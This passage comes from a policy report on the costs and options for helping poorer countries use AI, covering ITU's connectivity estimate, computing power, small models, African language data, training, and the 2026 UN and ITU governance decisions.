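The lower total comes to about 1,300 dollars for each of the 2 billion people now offline. This average is misleading, partly because ITU started from an older estimate of 2.6 billion people offline, which would give 1,000 dollars each. Much of the money would also go to people who are already online but have slow connections, expensive data or weak skills.

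The cost of getting someone online also varies widely. ITU assumes fibre in and around cities, 4G to fixed receivers in rural areas, and satellites in the most remote places. Someone who already has a good mobile signal needs none of these. Suppose this person lives in a country where the average income is 1,175 dollars a year, the ceiling for low-income countries, and mobile data costs 6.1 percent of that. Cutting the price to the 2 percent target would take a subsidy of about 48 dollars a year, or 240 over five years. With a 50-dollar phone and 100 dollars of training, the total is about 390 dollars. Connecting a family in a mountain village without power could cost many times more.

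According to ITU (2025), the acting head of the Saudi regulator said the total was nearly five times the 2020 estimate and showed how urgent the problem was. But by ITU's count, the number of people offline fell by about 400 million between the two studies, so the increase must come from higher prices and a more demanding definition of a good connection, not from more people needing one.

ITU priced targets for internet access, affordability and general digital skills. Its infrastructure component includes some data centres, but the targets do not cover AI chips, models or subscriptions. A 20-dollar monthly chatbot plan for each of the 2 billion people offline would cost another 480 billion dollars a year, almost as much as the roughly 520 billion a year that the connection estimate implies.

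Aid cannot pay for this, since official aid from all donor countries for all purposes came to a little over 200 billion dollars in 2024. Phone companies and their customers would have to pay for most of the networks, but companies build where they expect a profit. Governments can subsidise the rest with taxes, development bank loans or universal service funds, which collect a levy from operators to pay for service in unprofitable areas. Some of these funds have left much of their money unspent.

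Cheaper measures can also help. One of ITU's case studies is Colombia's tax exemption for low-cost smartphones. Better regulation accounts for only 0.02 percent of the total, but ITU expects its impact to be "massive" because bad rules keep the other gaps open. Alexander notes that ITU has also gathered billions of dollars in connectivity commitments under Bogdan-Martin, though these will connect people only if the money is spent.

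The main objection to the estimate is that it puts most of the money into infrastructure, while most offline people already live within range of a network. A government that mainly wants people to be able to use a text chatbot could aim for less than 20 megabits a second and reach more people with the same budget.

### Building, renting or sharing computing power

A national data centre gives a government the most control over its computing power, but it pays off only if its chips are in use much of the time. Suppose a chip costs 50,000 dollars over four years, including its share of the building, electricity and staff, and renting the same chip abroad costs three dollars an hour. Owning is cheaper only if people use the chip for more than about 16,700 of the 35,000 hours in those four years, or nearly half the time. The universities and ministries of a small country would struggle to use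 hundreds of chips that much.

India has enough users to try a national AI programme. In 2024, its government approved one worth about 1.25 billion dollars over five years. Much of the money subsidises chips in private data centres, so that researchers and start-ups can rent them for less than a dollar an hour. By late 2025, the government reported that about 38,000 chips were available. The programme has made chips cheaper to use, but there is not yet evidence that it has made Indians better off. A programme of the same size would cost Malawi around a tenth of a year's national income.

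Renting chips suits countries with small or irregular needs. The user pays only for the hours used, and the provider bears the risk that the chips become outdated. But renting has the same drawbacks as other foreign AI services, such as bills in foreign currency and the risk of losing access.

Several countries could also share a data centre, which would keep the chips busier than one country could. The European Union and its member states jointly fund shared supercomputers, and researchers apply for computing time. In Africa, a private company, Cassava Technologies, announced in 2025 that it would install Nvidia chips in South Africa and later in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Customers pay for this computing, so researchers without a budget will not get access unless someone subsidises them. A publicly funded centre could give them free computing time, but governments would first have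 to agree on which country hosts it, who pays and who gets priority.

ITU offers a small shared service called the AI for Good Sandbox. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) describes it as a platform where researchers, companies and officials can use common computing power, datasets and models. The Sandbox makes experiments cheaper, but a hospital system or a tax office needs computing power guaranteed for years.

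### Models small enough for a phone

A smaller model needs less computing power. A model's size depends mainly on how many numbers it contains and how precisely they are stored. At four bits per number, a common compressed format, a model with one billion numbers takes up about half a gigabyte, and one with four billion takes up about two gigabytes. A phone with four gigabytes of memory can run the first easily but can barely run the second, because the phone's other software needs memory too. InkubaLM, from the South African company Lelapa AI, has only 0.4 billion numbers and works in five African languages.

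This kind of model can run without an internet connection, so a health worker in a village with no signal could use it. Extra questions use battery power but add no fees. Adapting such a model to local needs also fits the World Bank's advice to build on existing tools.

The main objection to small models is that they store fewer facts, make more mistakes and are often worst in the languages whose speakers most need them. They would also run poorly on the cheapest phones. ITU's blueprint proposes developing a 20-dollar smartphone with 4G, but a phone at that price would probably have too little memory for a capable model, so its owner would do better to send questions to a data centre.

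Governments can also run open-source systems on a server and let people reach them by phone. ITU and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) are building one that gives farming advice to smallholders in Lesotho. FAO contributed 61,500 Swiss francs to ITU for the project in 2025, according to ITU's *Report on voluntary contributions and sponsorships received in 2025* (2026). ITU believes other countries could copy it, but they should first find out whether the farmers who use it harvest more.

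### Recording African languages

Data for low-resource languages are much cheaper than networks. In the African Next Voices project, researchers in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages, including everyday talk about farming, health and education. A $2.2 million Gates Foundation grant supported the work. That comes to about $240 per hour, or $120,000 per language.

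At the same rate, 500 more languages would cost about $60 million. The real cost would probably be higher, because smaller languages often have no standard spelling and few trained transcribers. That would still be a tiny fraction of the cost of new networks.

Other projects rely on volunteers. On Common Voice, a platform run by the Mozilla Foundation, people read sentences aloud and check one another's recordings. Volunteers have recorded more than 2,000 hours in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, more than the platform has for many European languages. Masakhane, a network of African researchers, builds datasets and tests, and several of its members worked on the IrokoBench tests.

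These projects have produced data that developers can use, but recordings do not help a farmer until someone builds a good service with them and pays to run it. The main objection is that if the recordings are free for everyone, a foreign company can use them to improve a product and sell it back to the speakers. Heeks would call this adverse digital incorporation. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, argues in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that governments should treat training data as a sovereign resource.

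Strict control also has a drawback, because a company that has to negotiate for data in a language with few paying customers may leave that language out. Researchers at the University of Pretoria helped develop a compromise, the Nwulite Obodo licence, under which users in developing countries get free access and others are expected to share some of the benefits. The licence is new, and a community with little money would find it hard to prove that a company had broken it.

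### Training people to use AI

Training is the main remedy for people who have access to AI but use it little or badly. ITU's estimate for training in general digital skills comes to about 100 dollars per course. Its own AI programmes are far too small to meet the need. The AI Skills Coalition, which ITU runs with companies and other partners, plans to train high-school teachers and set up AI clubs in Ghana, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire. Pupils aged 10 to 18 will learn practical AI and robotics, with priority for girls and rural communities.

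Google contributed 786,136 francs to these clubs in 2025. At 100 dollars per person, this would cover training for roughly 10,000 people in five countries with a combined population of more than 400 million. South Korea gave the coalition another 100,000 francs. The accounting firm Ernst & Young paid 185,051 francs for a project to teach girls about AI, and Japan paid 108,720 for training in AI technology and standards. These four contributions total about 1.2 million francs.

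ITU mostly reports how many people took part in its training. Japan's project trained 253 people from 16 countries in 2025, and an AI governance course in a project funded by the European Commission drew participants from 33 countries at its launch. These figures do not show whether officials wrote better rules afterwards or pupils found better jobs. The business trial in Kenya suggests that people need the judgement to reject bad advice, which is harder to teach than how to write a prompt.

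Companies that pay for training also have an interest in what people learn. A pupil who learns with Google's products may keep using them, and so may the school. The pupil can still benefit if the skills carry over to other tools. A government could protect itself by requiring courses to cover products from several companies, as well as general skills such as checking an answer against another source.

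### What governments have agreed

The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to give all member states a place to discuss AI. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* puts it at 2,200 participants from over 100 countries.

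In consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments put help with building AI capacity first, while most companies, researchers and civil society groups put safety first, according to Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue, giving developing nations equal standing*. The session's two chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, closed it with a summary that records a shared wish to narrow AI divides but does not oblige any government to pay for that. The next session is due in New York in 2027.

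The most direct funding proposal is a Global Fund on AI, which would help developing countries pay for skills, data and computing power. A UN advisory body recommended a fund in 2024, and Secretary-General António Guterres set a $3 billion target in February 2026. In July, the South Centre was still calling on governments to establish it. If the fund met its target, it would have $1.50 for each person now offline. The money could pay for a great deal of language data and shared computing, but hardly any networks.

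ITU's members finished their four-yearly conference in Doha on 27 November 2026. They agreed to support international AI standards, help developing countries build the skills to benefit from AI, and make internet access more affordable (Gibson, 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*). Of ITU's 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the conference's formal decisions, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

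These decisions direct the work of ITU's staff until the next conference. But the priorities ITU announced include no sum for AI in poorer countries, and it has so far assigned little money to such work. In May 2026, ITU's secretariat asked the Council for 1 million francs to pay 18 consultants and temporary staff for its AI for Good programme in 2026 and 2027, according to ITU's *Allocations of savings achieved in 2025 budget implementation* (2026). The money was to come from a one-off surplus, and the draft resolution included a request for advice on how to keep the programme going afterwards.

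| Measure | Status | Money |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Chairs' summary | None committed |
| UN Global Fund on AI | Proposal | Target of 3 billion dollars |
| Africa AI Fund | Proposal in a declaration by African governments, April 2025 | Target of 60 billion dollars |
| ITU conference priorities, November 2026 | Agreed by member states | No separate sum announced for AI |
| ITU's AI for Good staff | Request to the Council, May 2026 | 1 million francs |
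| AI Skills Coalition | Contributions received in 2025 | 886,136 francs from Google and South Korea |

The largest sums in the table are targets, and the only money anyone has handed over is less than a million francs. Larger programmes exist elsewhere, such as India's chip subsidies, but national governments usually spend on their own citizens. ITU raises more for ordinary internet connections than for AI. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, gave ITU about 5.7 million francs in 2025 for Giga, their joint project to connect schools.

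### How far should ITU's role extend?

Before the Doha conference, the United States proposed new wording for ITU's main resolution on AI. The proposal would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and barred ITU from work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics, according to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, an opinion piece against the change. Five other proposals for the resolution, including one from African countries and another from China, India and Viet Nam, were more modest.

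ITU has restricted the provisional Final Acts to authorised users, so the public cannot see how the members settled the matter. The announced priorities include AI standards and skills but not AI regulation or ethics. This is consistent with a compromise, but a short press announcement is weak evidence of what a resolution contains. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) reports that governments agreed to expand ITU's work on AI.

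Like the United States, the EU and the Internet Society want limits on ITU's role. The Council of the EU's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026) praises ITU's work on connectivity and standards but defends a system in which companies, researchers and civil society help govern the internet alongside states. The Internet Society, a non-profit, opposed proposals that would have had ITU take on work that other technical bodies already do.

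Poorer countries have a reason to want a larger role for ITU, because each has one vote there, while few have any influence over an American or Chinese AI company. But a vote does not guarantee influence. In Doha, Nele Leosk of Estonia defeated Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe, the incumbent head of ITU's development bureau, which left no African among the agency's five top elected officials.

The wider dispute is about whether any international body should oversee AI. The United States rejected such oversight in September 2026, as it had at the UN Security Council a year earlier. Training teachers or recording Hausa does not require a global regulator, so this work could continue without American agreement on oversight. But a large UN fund would be harder to fill if the United States, which has the richest AI companies, distrusted the UN's role.

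Some developing countries also worry that safety rules could keep them out. At the General Assembly that month, Pakistan supported calls to slow the development of the most advanced AI but warned that this "must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). South Korea proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country misses out on AI's basic benefits. Limiting access to a dangerous model may be justified, but a limit based on nationality will make access more unequal.

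### American or Chinese suppliers

Most remedies leave poorer countries dependent on foreign suppliers. American companies dominate cloud computing and advanced chips. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish many of the leading open-weight models, and Huawei sells network equipment across Africa. Even ITU's AI for Good summit relies on sponsors from both countries, which in 2025 included Microsoft (180,000 francs) and China Telecom (187,500 francs).

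Competition between American and Chinese suppliers may bring buyers lower prices or free training. But American export rules can cut off chips or cloud services, and a Chinese model may avoid subjects that China's government censors. Nobody can take back an open-weight model that a country has already downloaded, but its developer can stop publishing better versions. A ministry can make switching suppliers easier by keeping its data in a standard format and testing a second supplier's model before it needs one.

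### Electricity, schools and clinics

The most basic disagreement is whether scarce public money should go to AI at all. Governments in low-income countries spend roughly ten dollars per person a year on health. ITU's average cost of connecting one person, spread over five years, is 260 dollars a year, so these governments cannot pay it themselves. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2022 that bringing modern energy to everyone in Africa by 2030 would cost about 25 billion dollars a year. That is less than 5 percent of the annual cost of connecting the world.

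Electricity is the easiest investment to justify, because people need it whether or not AI turns out to help them. It keeps vaccines cold and lets children study after dark, and it also charges phones and powers mobile masts. Even a government that is unsure about AI has good reason to start there.

Schools and clinics are harder to judge, because AI can be very cheap once people have electricity and a connection. For 10,000 dollars, a district could pay one or two clinicians for a year or, at four cents a patient, run the model behind AI Consult for 250,000 visits. But the software can only advise a clinician who is already there, and the Kenyan trial did not show that it helped more patients recover. A district with no clinician should therefore hire one first, though it might be reasonable to try the software in a district that already has several.

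In schools, AI competes for money with methods that have a longer record. In 2023, a panel of education researchers convened by the World Bank and other agencies rated two such methods among the most cost-effective ways to improve learning: giving teachers detailed lesson plans with coaching, and grouping pupils by level instead of age. It rated buying equipment such as computers without changing the teaching among the least cost-effective. The tutoring trials in Sierra Leone and Nigeria did change the teaching, and their results justify further trials. But neither trial compared tutoring with coaching, so a ministry would still need to find out which achieves more for the same money.

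This objection applies mainly to taxes and aid. A phone company that decides not to build a mast will not build a clinic instead, and neither will Google if it stops paying for AI clubs. But governments also support private projects with tax breaks, cheap land and subsidised electricity. A data centre that receives this support uses public money, even if the investor pays for the building.
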